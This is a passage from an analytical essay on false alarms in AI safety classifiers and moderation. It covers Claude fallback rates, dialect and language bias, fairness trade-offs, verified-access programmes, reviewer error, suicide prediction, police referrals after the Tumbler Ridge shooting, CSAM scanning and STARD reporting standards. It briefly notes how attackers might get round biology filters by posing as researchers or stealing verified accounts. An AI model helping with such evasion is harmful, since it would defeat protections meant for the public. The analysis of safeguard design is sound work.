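Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) gave the launch average as under 5% of sessions, but outside testers found that the rate depended heavily on the subject. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Artificial Analysis recorded fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in its index, mostly science questions. Another company, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Sessions and test questions aren't directly comparable, but for someone who used Fable 5 only for biology, the Vals AI figure would have been a better guide than the average.

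One flag can also lead to another for the same person. According to Anthropic's support article, a conversation stays on the fallback model after a flag switches it there. A user who switches back may trigger the filter again, because the original request is still part of the conversation.

Some users also pay for blocked requests. If a filter for biology, distillation or AI development stops a request before the model has written anything, Anthropic still charges for it, to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. It doesn't charge for early blocks in other categories, such as cybersecurity. The company says the charged categories had its lowest false-positive rates as of September 2026. But if it counts a virologist's blocked question as a correct alarm, its false-positive rate for biology could be very low even while it blocks and charges virologists many times a day.

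The August 2026 update, which cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%, helped some users much more than others. A footnote to Anthropic's announcement reportedly gave the fall in all fallbacks, whatever their subject, for each product:

| Product | Fall in all fallbacks | Implied share that were about biology before the update |
|---|---|---|
| Claude.ai | 67% | 79% |
| Cowork (an agent for office work) | 55% | 65% |
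| Claude Code | 17% | 20% |
| Developer platform | 7% | 8% |

The last column divides each drop by 85%. It assumes that biology fallbacks fell equally in every product and that other fallbacks didn't change. If so, most fallbacks in the chat product had been about biology, while programmers had mostly triggered other filters and saw little reduction in fallbacks.

These percentages don't show which product's users had the most false alarms, because they leave out the starting rates. A 67% drop from 1% of sessions is smaller in absolute terms than a 17% drop from 10%. The percentages also include correct alarms and average over all of a product's users. A virologist on Claude.ai may have seen no improvement, since the new filter still blocks virology.

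### Dialect and identity

Virologists get flagged because their questions resemble dangerous ones, while other users get flagged because of how they write or whom they write about. Most of the evidence on the latter group comes from filters for hate speech and abuse. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) reviews this evidence before presenting its own tests. All three authors have ties to Tuteliq, which develops systems for detecting harmful behaviour online.

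One source of error is the training data. Dixon and colleagues showed in 2018 that classifiers can mistake the names of groups for signs of abuse. If most training examples containing the word "gay" are insults, a classifier may learn to treat the word itself as evidence of an insult.

The people who label the data are another source of false alarms. In 2019, Sap and colleagues found that models trained on widely used hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive as other tweets. When the researchers told annotators which dialect a tweet was probably in, the annotators were significantly less likely to call it offensive. This kind of error is hard to find with an ordinary test, because if the test labels come from annotators who misread the dialect, a wrongly flagged tweet counts as a correct alarm and the false-positive rate looks lower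 than it is.

Newer studies still find gaps. *How AI Fails* (2025) compared a toxicity classifier's scores on posts in African American English and standard American English, and found a higher false-positive rate for African American English at every threshold except the extremes. Moving a single threshold for all users could therefore change the size of the gap but not eliminate it. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites another study in which harmful-content detectors disproportionately flagged text resembling African American English, even when the text didn't state the writer's race.

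A classifier with a low average false-positive rate can still have very different rates for different groups of users. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) tested models that detect emotions in text. SpanEmo had the lowest average false-positive rate but also the largest difference between groups. It wrongly detected emotions in 25% of cases when the text had few features of African American English, and in 60% when it had many. The best-performing models also tended to falsely detect anger and disgust. Although these models aren't safety classifiers, a classifier that looks for threats of violence could make the same mistake, and its flags can lead to a police report.

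It is unclear how much of this applies to filters for biological weapons or cyberattacks. Those filters are designed to detect technical content, so dialect may matter less. Nobody seems to have published their false-positive rates by dialect.

### Languages

Sabadin and colleagues ran five open systems on tests of hate-speech detection in eleven languages. Native speakers had written or checked the test cases. The harmless cases were hard negatives, such as replies that quote a hateful statement in order to condemn it. The harmful cases expressed hatred without slurs, profanity or explicit insults. Results for three of the systems show the main pattern:

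| System | Language | Harmless cases flagged | Hateful cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | English | 52.7% | 60.7% |
| | Arabic | 4.3% | 100% |
| | Hindi in Latin script | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | English | 26.2% | 8.6% |
| | Arabic | 28.7% | 63.4% |
| | Hindi in Latin script | 19.9% | 77.1% |
| PolyGuard | English | 60.7% | 0.7% |
| | Arabic | 69.0% | 15.9% |
| | Hindi in Latin script | 56.7% | 40.0% |

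Qwen3Guard and PolyGuard are language models trained to moderate content. Their false-positive rates here are high because every harmless case is a hard negative and because the models were built to judge requests to a chatbot, not hate speech. The differences in these rates between languages are more informative than the rates themselves.

For these two models, the languages differed mainly in miss rates. The gap in false-positive rates between the best and worst of the eleven languages was no larger than expected by chance. Qwen3Guard's gap in miss rates was 69 percentage points, compared with 24 expected by chance. This test is therefore only weak evidence that speakers of some languages get more false alarms from current models, but good evidence that they get less protection.

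Comparing groups on false alarms alone is risky. Users writing Hindi in Latin script were the worst protected because the three systems could hardly process their messages, yet each system had its lowest false-positive rate on those messages. The keyword list never flagged a harmless one because its Hindi entries are in a different script and match nothing.

A larger model doesn't necessarily fix this. Across nine of the languages, average AUROC rose from 0.65 for a small version of Qwen3Guard to 0.81 for the 8B version. In Arabic it rose only from 0.55 to 0.59, and in Hindi it stayed at 0.54, close to chance. Native speakers labelling the same cases did much better, with an average accuracy across the two classes of 86% in Arabic and 92% in Hindi, so it was possible to tell the cases apart.

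Chance alone can produce large gaps between groups' measured error rates when each group has few test cases. In simulations by Sabadin and colleagues, ten languages all had a true error rate of 10%, but the best and worst measured rates differed by an average of 9.2 percentage points with 100 cases per language and 4.6 points with 400. Comparing groups takes much larger samples when a deployed filter's false-positive rate is near 0.05%. A developer would need roughly 20,000 harmless exchanges from one group to have an 80% chance of detecting that its rate is 0.1% instead.

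### Equal error rates, unequal precision

Suppose a developer does manage to equalise the error rates. The filter detects 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless exchanges in two groups of users, but attacks are ten times as common in the first. With 100,000 exchanges from each group, the results are:

| | Prevalence | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 1% | 900 | 990 | 48% |
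| Group B | 0.1% | 90 | 999 | 8% |

A harmless exchange has a 1% chance of being flagged in both groups. But if the developer banned the sender of every flagged exchange, about half of the bans in group A would be mistakes, compared with 11 out of 12 in group B.

The developer could try to make precision equal instead. In 2017, Alexandra Chouldechova published an identity that shows what this would require, in work on tools that predict whether defendants will reoffend. With prevalence π, detection rate D, false-positive rate F and precision P,

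F = π / (1 − π) × (1 − P) / P × D.

This is the odds form of Bayes' rule, solved for F. If two groups have the same D and P but a different π, their F must also differ. To raise group B's precision to 48% while detecting 90% of attacks, the filter would have to cut its false-positive rate for that group to about 0.1%. Harmless exchanges in group A would then be ten times as likely to be flagged as those in group B.

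*Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (2025) lists several definitions of fairness, including equal detection rates and equal false-positive rates across groups. A filter can satisfy both, but if attacks are more common in one group than another, it can't also have equal precision unless it raises no false alarms or catches no attacks. Better engineering can reduce all the errors, but the conflict remains as long as there are any false alarms.

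The cost-minimising threshold provides another kind of equality because it is the same probability of attack for every sender. If the probabilities are accurate, exchanges that are equally likely to be attacks are treated the same. Groups can still have different false-positive rates and precision, because one group may send many more harmless exchanges that look suspicious.

Whether to compare groups by false-positive rate or precision depends on what a flag leads to. If it only leads to a weaker answer, the false-positive rate is the right measure, along with how much each false alarm hurts harmless users, because they care about how often they get a weaker answer. Precision matters more once the developer treats a flag as evidence against a person. The false-positive rate is also easier to compare because developers rarely know how common attacks are in each group.

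Equal false-positive rates still aren't a sensible goal for every pair of groups. A filter could equalize false alarms between virologists and cooks only by letting through attacks that resemble virology, or by flagging more cooks, which would help nobody. Accepting more false alarms for virologists provides some protection, though perhaps too little to justify them. A dialect is not evidence of danger, so extra false alarms for its speakers add no protection, which makes the dialect gap harder to defend even if it is much smaller.

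### Separate thresholds

A developer could give each group its own threshold. Suppose a classifier's threshold flags 1% of harmless messages in standard English, and the scores of those messages follow a normal distribution. If harmless messages in a certain dialect have the same spread but score half a standard deviation higher on average, the same threshold flags 3.4% of them. Raising the dialect's threshold by half a standard deviation brings the rate back to 1%.

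This correction may cause the classifier to miss more harmful messages in the dialect. It still catches 90% of them if their scores are also half a standard deviation higher, but only about 78% if they aren't. Because people often abuse others in their own community, the lower rate could leave the dialect's speakers less protected. Sabadin and colleagues raise this objection to lowering a filter's sensitivity for one dialect.

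Another of the five systems, a toxicity classifier, gave harmless cases a typical score of 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese. With a single threshold of 0.5, it therefore missed more hate in French and raised more false alarms in Portuguese. Separate thresholds for each language could even out those errors, but the classifier's AUROC was between 0.52 and 0.64 in every language, so no threshold would make it good at distinguishing hateful cases from harmless ones.

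The developer also has to know which group a message belongs to. Language is easy to detect, but dialect, race and profession are not, and guessing them means building a profile of the user. *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* describes prompting a language model to predict both the label and the other variables that a fairness goal depends on. An attacker can exploit any guess based on the text, for example by writing like a virologist if messages that seem to come from virologists get a higher threshold.

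### Verified access

With verification, the developer checks who a user is instead of guessing, then applies looser filters to that user. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved professionals its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with biology filters that allow more research. Anthropic says all its other safeguards stay in place for these users. Its Cyber Verification Program does something similar for defensive security work.

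Such programmes can remove many false alarms quickly because the errors are concentrated among a few users. If one user in 200 gets all the false alarms and the developer verifies half of those users, the overall false-positive rate falls from 0.05% to 0.025%. The specialists who weren't verified still get two false alarms a day. The overall rate would be the same if the developer had instead halved the false alarms for everyone.

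Access programmes have so far mostly favoured established organisations. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for "select institutions" that have service agreements with the company, which also weighs their biosafety and security controls. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers with beneficial aims. Students and independent researchers can face the same friction but have no service agreement.

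Location has mattered too. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, only a set of US organisations could use it, though the company said it was working with the US government to include more domestic and international partners. Life scientists and security teams can now apply, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. But for months, a qualified virologist outside the first set of organisations had no way to use the strongest model for professional work.

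Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* offers labs free and discounted subscriptions, but a principal investigator at an academic or non-profit institution has to apply and can then add lab members. The scheme doesn't loosen the filters, and biologists and chemists on it could at first use only Opus models. If a verification programme used the same application rule, a doctoral student would need a supervisor's help to join, and an amateur could not join at all.

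One defence of these programmes is that the people left out are no worse off than if nobody had access. But once the developer has verified the largest laboratories, it loses some of the public filter's best-informed critics, so it has less incentive to improve the filter. Researchers with access also gain an advantage over those without it.

Verification also reduces users' privacy, because the developer has to learn who they are and what they work on, and may want to keep records to investigate misuse. Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which the company began introducing in autumn 2026, let a business store this data on its own cloud systems and, by default, do any human review itself. That helps a hospital or a bank more than a freelancer, who has neither the infrastructure nor a separate team to do the review.

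The remaining worry is that attackers will get verified. If 10,000 specialists each avoid two false alarms a day, the programme prevents 7.3 million false alarms a year. If a missed attack is as bad as a million false alarms, then by this rough calculation the programme is worthwhile as long as it lets through no more than about seven extra attacks a year.

Attackers won't be a random sample of applicants, so an allowance of seven for 10,000 vetted people may be less generous than it sounds. The looser the filters on verified accounts, the more attackers gain by stealing one, bribing its owner or applying under false pretences. Anthropic warns that sophisticated actors know how to make dangerous work look like ordinary research, and cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably have offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. A state laboratory could presumably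 supply scientists with genuine credentials. Some of the extra attacks could also do far more harm than the average missed attack, because the people behind them would have the skills to use the answers.

Developers can limit the danger by watching verified accounts more closely, since there are far fewer of them than public ones. They can also loosen only the filters that block a user's work. In an email published by Fintable (2026), Anthropic's safeguards team told a member of the Cyber Verification Program that the company would keep blocking ransomware development whatever the user's status.

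### Appeals

Verified users still get false alarms. The same email invites them to report suspected false positives through an escalation form, after checking that their approval covers the blocked activity. Anthropic's staff then review the block. Ordinary users of Fable 5 can use the "Send feedback" button, which may help Anthropic improve the filter, but the company doesn't promise them a decision on their case.

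Appeals are a reasonable remedy only when errors are rare. A specialist who got two false alarms a day and spent five minutes reporting each would lose about 60 hours a year. To help that person, a successful appeal has to change how the filter treats similar requests in future. Releasing the one blocked answer isn't enough, since the user may no longer need it by then.

Appeals also can't fix a rule that the filter applies correctly. If the policy is to block professional virology and a virologist asks Fable 5 how viruses enter cells, a reviewer will find no error. The only remedy is to change the policy or give the virologist verified access.

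Complaints don't reliably show which users bear the false alarms. People are more likely to complain if they notice the flag, know where to report it, write the reviewers' language well and expect an answer. Suppose security engineers report one false alarm in ten and students report one in 200. If each group has 1,000 false alarms, the developer receives 100 reports from the engineers and five from the students, and may conclude that false alarms rarely affect students. Reviewing a random sample of flagged exchanges from each group would show that both have equally many.

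## What changes when an alarm leads to human review, a ban or a report?

The harsher the response to a flag, the fewer false alarms a developer can tolerate. The cost-based threshold shows how many fewer. Let C be the harm that a response does to an innocent user, and B the harm it averts when the user is a real attacker. With prevalence π and detection rate D, the response breaks even when the false-positive rate is

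F = π / (1 − π) × D × B / C.

If the response to an alarm does ten times as much harm to innocent users, the false-positive rate has to be ten times lower. The next table assumes that 0.01% of exchanges are attacks, that the classifier catches 95% of them, and that each attack caught prevents 1,000 times the harm of one needlessly weak answer. The harms in the second column are invented.

| Response to a flag | Harm to an innocent user | Break-even precision | Break-even false-positive rate |
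|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker answer | 1 | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| A stranger reads the conversation | 10 | 1% | 0.95% |
| Ban | 100 | 9% | 0.095% |
| Police report | 10,000 | 91% | 0.00095% |

Harsher responses may also prevent more harm. A ban doesn't stop someone who already owns a gun, but the police might. If a police report prevents 100 times as much harm as the table assumes, its break-even precision falls from 91% to 9%. Much of the disagreement over when AI companies should call the police comes from different assumptions about this ratio, which nobody has measured.

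### The reviewers' workload

Developers usually put a person between the classifier and the harshest responses. On a chatbot with a billion messages a day, every 0.01% of messages flagged means 100,000 reviews. If a review takes five minutes and a reviewer reads for six hours a day, the numbers are:

| Flag rate | Reviews a day | Reviewers on duty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000,000 | about 13,900 |
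| 0.01% | 100,000 | about 1,390 |
| 0.001% | 10,000 | about 139 |

Grouping flags by account would reduce reviewers' work, but reading the surrounding conversation would add to it. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group at OpenAI that can't keep up with the disturbing messages it has to read. One former reviewer felt as if she read people's diaries for a living. Users lose some privacy whenever a flag goes to review, even if the reviewer dismisses it in seconds.

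Human reviewers also make errors. Suppose 1% of the 100,000 daily flags are real, and reviewers confirm 90% of the real ones and 2% of the false ones. They confirm 900 real flags and 1,980 false ones, so precision rises from 1% to 31%. If the company banned the user behind every confirmed flag, about two thirds of the bans would still be mistakes.

### Looking for rare things

Those reviewers may be less accurate than the example assumes, because people are more likely to miss things they seldom find. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

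Fleck and Mitroff (2007) argued in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* that many of these misses were slips by people who had got used to pressing "no". When they let volunteers correct their last answer, the effect largely disappeared. In later experiments with harder images, including simulated baggage X-rays, the effect persisted even when participants could correct their answers.

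Experts also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. Radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half had cancer, they missed 12%.

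Reviewers see only flagged conversations, so the prevalence they face is the share of flags that are real, which is the classifier's precision. A more precise classifier saves them time and may also make them more accurate. A developer could get some of that gain in accuracy by planting known harmful conversations in the queue, as airports do with fictional weapons on X-ray screens. The developer could also use the planted cases to measure how often reviewers miss harmful conversations.

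Reading conversations may not work like searching images. Levari and colleagues (2018) found the opposite effect in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*. Volunteers judged whether proposed studies were ethical, and as clearly unethical proposals became rarer, they began rejecting ambiguous ones they would have accepted before. A moderator who rarely sees a real threat might similarly start to treat dark jokes as threats. Later work suggests that people tend to miss rare targets when they learn after each decision whether they were right, and tend to widen the category when they don't. Moderators seldom get this feedback because they seldom learn what a user went on to do.

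Reviewers can also trust automated judgments too much. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists judged about 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were about 80% and 20%. A moderator who sees a high danger score before reading the conversation might make the same mistake, and the review would then add less protection than a second independent check.

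Too many false alarms can make people stop paying attention, which is called alert fatigue. Van der Sijs and colleagues (2006) reviewed studies of hospital software that warns doctors about dangerous prescriptions and found that doctors overrode 49% to 96% of the warnings. Many overrides were reasonable because the warning didn't apply to the patient, but dismissing warnings can become a habit. In a study by Ancker and colleagues (2017), clinicians became about 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one they received during a patient's visit.

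Security teams, whose false-alarm problem Axelsson predicted in 1999, describe something similar. In surveys and interviews for *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022), analysts attributed most of their false alarms to "benign triggers", where the software correctly detected the behaviour it was looking for but the behaviour had a legitimate explanation. Adjusting the detector wouldn't help much with these, because someone has to know the context. The same thing happens with a chatbot when a crime writer asks questions about murder.

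### Suicide risk

Hospitals have tried for years to predict which patients will die by suicide. *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (Belsher et al., 2019) reviewed 64 models from studies of more than 14 million people. Most models classified people well overall, but most of those that predicted deaths had a precision of 1% or less. Precision is low because suicide is rare. If 14 in 100,000 people die by suicide in a year, a model that identifies 80% of them and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else has a precision of about 0.2%.

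Machine learning algorithms still predict suicide and self-harm poorly. Spittal and colleagues (2025) combined 53 studies in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*. Of the people the algorithms classed as high risk, about 6% later died by suicide, and fewer than 20% returned to health services after harming themselves. The algorithms also missed more than half of the people who later died by suicide or returned after self-harm, classing them as low risk.

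Such flags can still be useful if the response is gentle. Ross and colleagues (2021) estimated that regular contact with flagged primary care patients in the US could be cost-effective if about 1% of them would otherwise attempt suicide. For a course of therapy, which costs more, the figure was about 2%. A 1% risk would not justify a harsher response, such as sending the police.

A chatbot's classifier has an easier task in one respect, because it detects what people say now rather than predicting what they will do over the next year. In the mental-health chatbot audit described earlier, more than half of the flags were correct, but this meant only that the user showed signs of risk, whether or not they later attempted suicide. Harsh responses are meant to prevent actions, and a user whose words are correctly flagged may never act on them.

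Having people review every message that shows signs of suicidal thoughts or intent would also be impractical. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages do, so a chatbot that receives a billion messages a day would get 500,000 of them daily. Reviewing them would require nearly 7,000 people on duty, even if the classifier raised no false alarms.

OpenAI said in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that it didn't refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. It relies mostly on ChatGPT itself, which it trains to respond with support and point people to crisis lines. If the automated system and trained reviewers detect acute distress, parents who have linked their account to their teenager's may get an alert that leaves out the conversation itself.

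In May 2026, OpenAI added "safety summaries", short notes about earlier warning signs that ChatGPT can use in later conversations. On difficult test cases spread over several conversations, the share of safe responses improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. But a mistaken note could carry one false alarm into many conversations. In OpenAI's own evaluations, the notes scored an average of 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, which suggests some contain errors. Users showed no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with and without the notes. This suggests the notes don't make everyday chats worse, but it doesn't show how they affect a novelist writing about suicide.

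Some families argue that OpenAI had warnings and did too little. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued the company that August. They allege that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, but that nobody stepped in. OpenAI denies responsibility and says ChatGPT urged him more than 100 times to seek help. If the family's figures are right, a more sensitive classifier would have changed little. According to OpenAI's *Update on mental health-related work*, a court has since coordinated several such cases into a single California proceeding, and the plaintiffs' lawyers plan to file more.

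### The account in Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at a secondary school, and then herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account the previous June. Ann O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote in a letter to Canada's AI minister that an automated system had detected the account and human reviewers had then considered both a ban and a police referral. They didn't find "credible and imminent planning", the company's threshold for a referral.

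According to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by The Standard, about a dozen employees debated the case. Some saw signs of real-world violence and urged company leaders to alert the authorities, but the leaders decided against it. *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT* (2026) reports that OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police only after the shooting.

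The ban also failed to keep her off ChatGPT. After police released her name, OpenAI found a second account that its system for catching repeat offenders had missed. A ban without a report can make an attacker harder to watch, because it closes the account that reviewers already know about.

OpenAI defended its high threshold for reporting people by arguing that reporting more of them would also cause harm. *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, by the law firm Edelson, quotes OpenAI's concern that an unannounced police visit could cause a young person "distress". Edelson, which represents the Raine family, wants OpenAI to disclose what it knew in June 2025.

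The reviewers in June 2025 didn't know which of the alarming accounts belonged to a future killer, though in hindsight eight deaths seem to outweigh any number of distressing police visits. Suppose reviewers see 10,000 equally alarming accounts a year, and ten of the owners go on to attack someone. Reporting every account would send the police to 9,990 people who would never have attacked anyone. That might be worthwhile if the police made a quiet phone call, but perhaps not if armed officers arrived at the door. OpenAI hasn't published how many accounts it bans for violence, so outsiders can't replace these invented numbers with real ones. It's also unknown whether reporting the killer's account would have prevented the shooting.

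O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had loosened its criteria "several months ago", which suggests that the change came before the shooting. A user no longer has to discuss a target, means and timing before the company makes a report, and under the new criteria it would have reported this account. O'Leary did not mention any review of accounts banned under the old criteria, though such a review might have caught this case. O'Leary also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of repeat offenders, and periodic checks of the automated systems' thresholds.

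British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September 2026 for failing to notify the police, according to *Attorney General’s statement on B.C. filing legal action against OpenAI* (Rossland Telegraph, 2026). *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that victims' families have also sued and that the province's attorney general has asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code. OpenAI is contesting an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents about its policies and the shooter's use of its products, according to *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (The Canadian Press, 2026). Much of the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT therefore remains unpublished.

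Lawsuits of this kind make misses more expensive for a developer. People who get a mistaken police visit attract less publicity and usually have less to sue over, so the legal pressure probably pushes companies to report more.

### Reports about threats

OpenAI made 200-odd police referrals in the third quarter of 2026, but without figures for earlier quarters, we can't tell whether the looser criteria led to more reports. At a billion messages a day, 200 referrals a quarter would be one for every 460 million messages. For half of those referrals to be correct, the whole process could wrongly report only about one message in a billion. A classifier alone is very unlikely to achieve that, so the accuracy of the reports depends almost entirely on the reviewers.

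OpenAI has also given no outcomes for the referrals as a group. Individual cases show how hard it would be to score them:

- In Florida, a 25-year-old man repeatedly told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month, and described waiting for her in a car park with a gun. OpenAI told the FBI. A Korean news report by 박 (2026), in *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*, says that he pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation, although his lawyer said he owned no guns.
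- In Brazil, the authorities held a farmer for 54 days after OpenAI passed on conversations in which he allegedly planned to kill his son and attack police officers. He denies guilt. As Rijo reports, his lawyer objects that investigators received his messages but not ChatGPT's replies.
- In San Francisco, Anthropic reported a user who had allegedly threatened its chief executive. The man told a newspaper that he was joking, and the police neither charged nor detained him, according to Grenada Chronicle's *The chatbot murder guide* (2026), a reprint of an Al Jazeera article.

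The Florida report looks correct. The San Francisco one may have been a false alarm, or the police may have talked to a man who would otherwise have become dangerous. A referral that prevents an attack can look the same afterwards as a referral of someone harmless, because no attack follows either one. Counting only convictions as successes would therefore treat many successful preventions as mistakes, and counting every case without an attack as a success would hide all the false alarms.

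Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, told Al Jazeera that current models can't reliably tell a hypothetical discussion from one likely to lead to harm. Jenin Younes, a civil liberties lawyer quoted in the same article, thinks forcing companies to build surveillance systems probably goes too far, but finds the worry about mass killings hard to dismiss.

A developer can partly avoid this choice by adding responses milder than a police report. Bot Mutiny reports that since July 2026, OpenAI has notified parents with linked accounts when it deactivates a teenager's account for violating its rules on violence. Alerting a parent requires less evidence than calling the police, but it could do serious harm if the teenager fears that parent.

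### Scanning for child sexual abuse material

Companies have been turning automated flags into police reports for longer with child sexual abuse material (CSAM) than with any other content. At the rates reported for 2026, OpenAI makes about 300 child safety reports for every police referral over a threat. US law requires companies to report apparent CSAM they find, which leaves them little discretion. Reviewers can also usually recognise an illegal image by looking at it, but to assess a threat they have to guess what someone will do.

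The oldest method is hash matching. Microsoft's PhotoDNA, released in 2009, converts each image into a numerical code and compares it with the codes of known abuse images. Newer classifiers are designed to recognise abuse images that nobody has catalogued. The European Commission's 2022 impact assessment for a proposed scanning law cited an estimate that PhotoDNA wrongly matches no more than one image in 50 billion. It also cited a classifier from Thorn, a child protection organisation, that could reach 99.9% precision while finding 80% of the abuse images in a test set.

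If abuse images made up half of that test set, the classifier's false-positive rate was about 0.08%. With the same error rates on a service where one image in 100,000 is abusive, about 1% of the flagged images would be abusive.

Figures from actual use are much lower than 99.9%:

| Source | Cases | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn, matches on EU accounts, second half of 2021 | 75 | 31 (41%) were CSAM |
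| Irish police, reports from the US clearinghouse, 2020 | 4,192 | 852 (20%) were CSAM |
| German federal police, reports from the US clearinghouse, 2024 | 205,728 | 106,353 (52%) were relevant under German criminal law |

LinkedIn used PhotoDNA. If PhotoDNA makes one error in 50 billion images, LinkedIn would have had to scan more than two trillion images to get 44 wrong matches, far more than it could have scanned, so the matching itself was probably not at fault. The list of known images may have included some that weren't illegal, or LinkedIn's reviewers may have applied a different definition. A very low error rate for the technology therefore doesn't guarantee a low error rate for the reports.

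The police figures aren't direct measures of precision either. A report can be irrelevant in Germany because the image is legal there but not in the US, or because the report contains too little information to act on. Irish police classed 471 reports, or 11%, as clearly not CSAM, including pictures of children playing on a beach. Most of the other reports were neither confirmed as CSAM nor clearly innocent.

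The Commission tried to judge the whole system in a 2023 report on the temporary EU law that permitted voluntary scanning. Companies had measured errors in different ways or not at all, and many countries couldn't say how many reports had led to convictions or to the rescue of children. The Commission concluded that it had too little data to determine whether the scanning was proportionate, but it saw no sign that the scanning was disproportionate.

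Hill (2022) reported one false alarm in the New York Times. In February 2021, a San Francisco father photographed his toddler's swollen groin because a nurse had asked for pictures before a video appointment. Google's classifier flagged the photos, and Google disabled his account and reported him. He lost his email, his contacts, years of family photos and his phone number. The police obtained his data with a warrant, investigated, and found that he had committed no crime. Google still refused to restore the account, and nothing obliged it to.

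Defenders of scanning reply that such cases are rare compared with the crimes it uncovers. The German police received over 100,000 relevant reports in one year, and without scanning they might never have learned of many of these cases. When a change in EU privacy law led some companies to stop scanning in December 2020, the US clearinghouse recorded a 58% fall in EU-related reports over the next 18 weeks. Defenders also point out that several people normally check a report before police go to a suspect's home. That reply is reasonable for arrests but less so for bans, which companies can impose before the police have looked at the report.

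The checks also depend on the police having time for them. *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (Grossman, Pfefferkorn, Thiel and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with police officers, company staff and employees of the clearinghouse. Officers said they had far more reports than they could investigate, and often couldn't tell from a report whether it would lead to someone who had shared an old image or to a child in immediate danger.

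## What do medical testing and screening suggest developers should report?

Medicine has had a problem similar to the European Commission's trouble with inconsistent error figures: studies of diagnostic tests often left out crucial information. In 2003, a group of researchers and journal editors published STARD (Standards for Reporting Diagnostic Accuracy), a checklist of what every such study should report. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma et al., 2015) revised the list, which now has 30 items.

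### What medicine asks of a test report

STARD compares the test under study with a reference standard, which is the best available method of finding out whether a patient has the disease. For a suspicious mammogram, that is usually a biopsy. Many of the items have a close equivalent for a safety classifier:

| STARD 2015 item | Equivalent for a safety classifier |
|---|---|
| Intended use of the test and its role alongside other tests | What a flag triggers, and whether the classifier is the first or second stage of a cascade |
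| Where, when and how the study found its participants | Whether the exchanges came from live traffic, a benchmark or paid attackers |
| The reference standard, and whether the people applying it knew the test result | Who labelled the exchanges, under which rules, and whether they could see the classifier's score |
| The threshold, and whether the researchers fixed it in advance | The same |
| Severity of disease in the sick, and other conditions in those without the disease | Types of attack, and the share of hard negatives |
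| A table of test results against the truth | Counts of true alarms, false alarms, misses and correct passes |
| Estimates of accuracy with confidence intervals | The same |

These details matter partly because of the spectrum effect. Bossuyt and colleagues explain that a test's error rates vary with how patients present and which tests they have already had.

The table of counts may be the most useful item. The audit of the mental-health chatbot included one, so readers can calculate its precision and see that six cases are too few to establish its detection rate with much certainty, neither of which they could do from a percentage alone.

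Publishing a checklist doesn't ensure that people follow it. In the decade after the first version of STARD, studies reported only about 1.4 more items on average. *Adherence to the Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy (STARD) 2015 Guidelines* examined 74 studies of emergency ultrasound and found that they reported an average of 19.7 of the checklist's 30 items.

Making a reporting standard mandatory may improve reporting. *Has the quality of reporting improved since it became mandatory* compares articles published in *Radiology* before and after the journal required STARD. The share that explained whether patients were a consecutive, random or convenience series rose from 56% to 93%, but the share that gave the setting and dates rose only from 56% to 63%. The comparison covers just 66 articles.

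*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and Liu, 2025) adds 18 new or modified items for tests that use AI. *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* includes one item on whether the dataset has the distribution of disease expected where the test will be used, and another on whether the developers store the outputs so that others can audit them. A benchmark in which half the examples are attacks would fail the first item.

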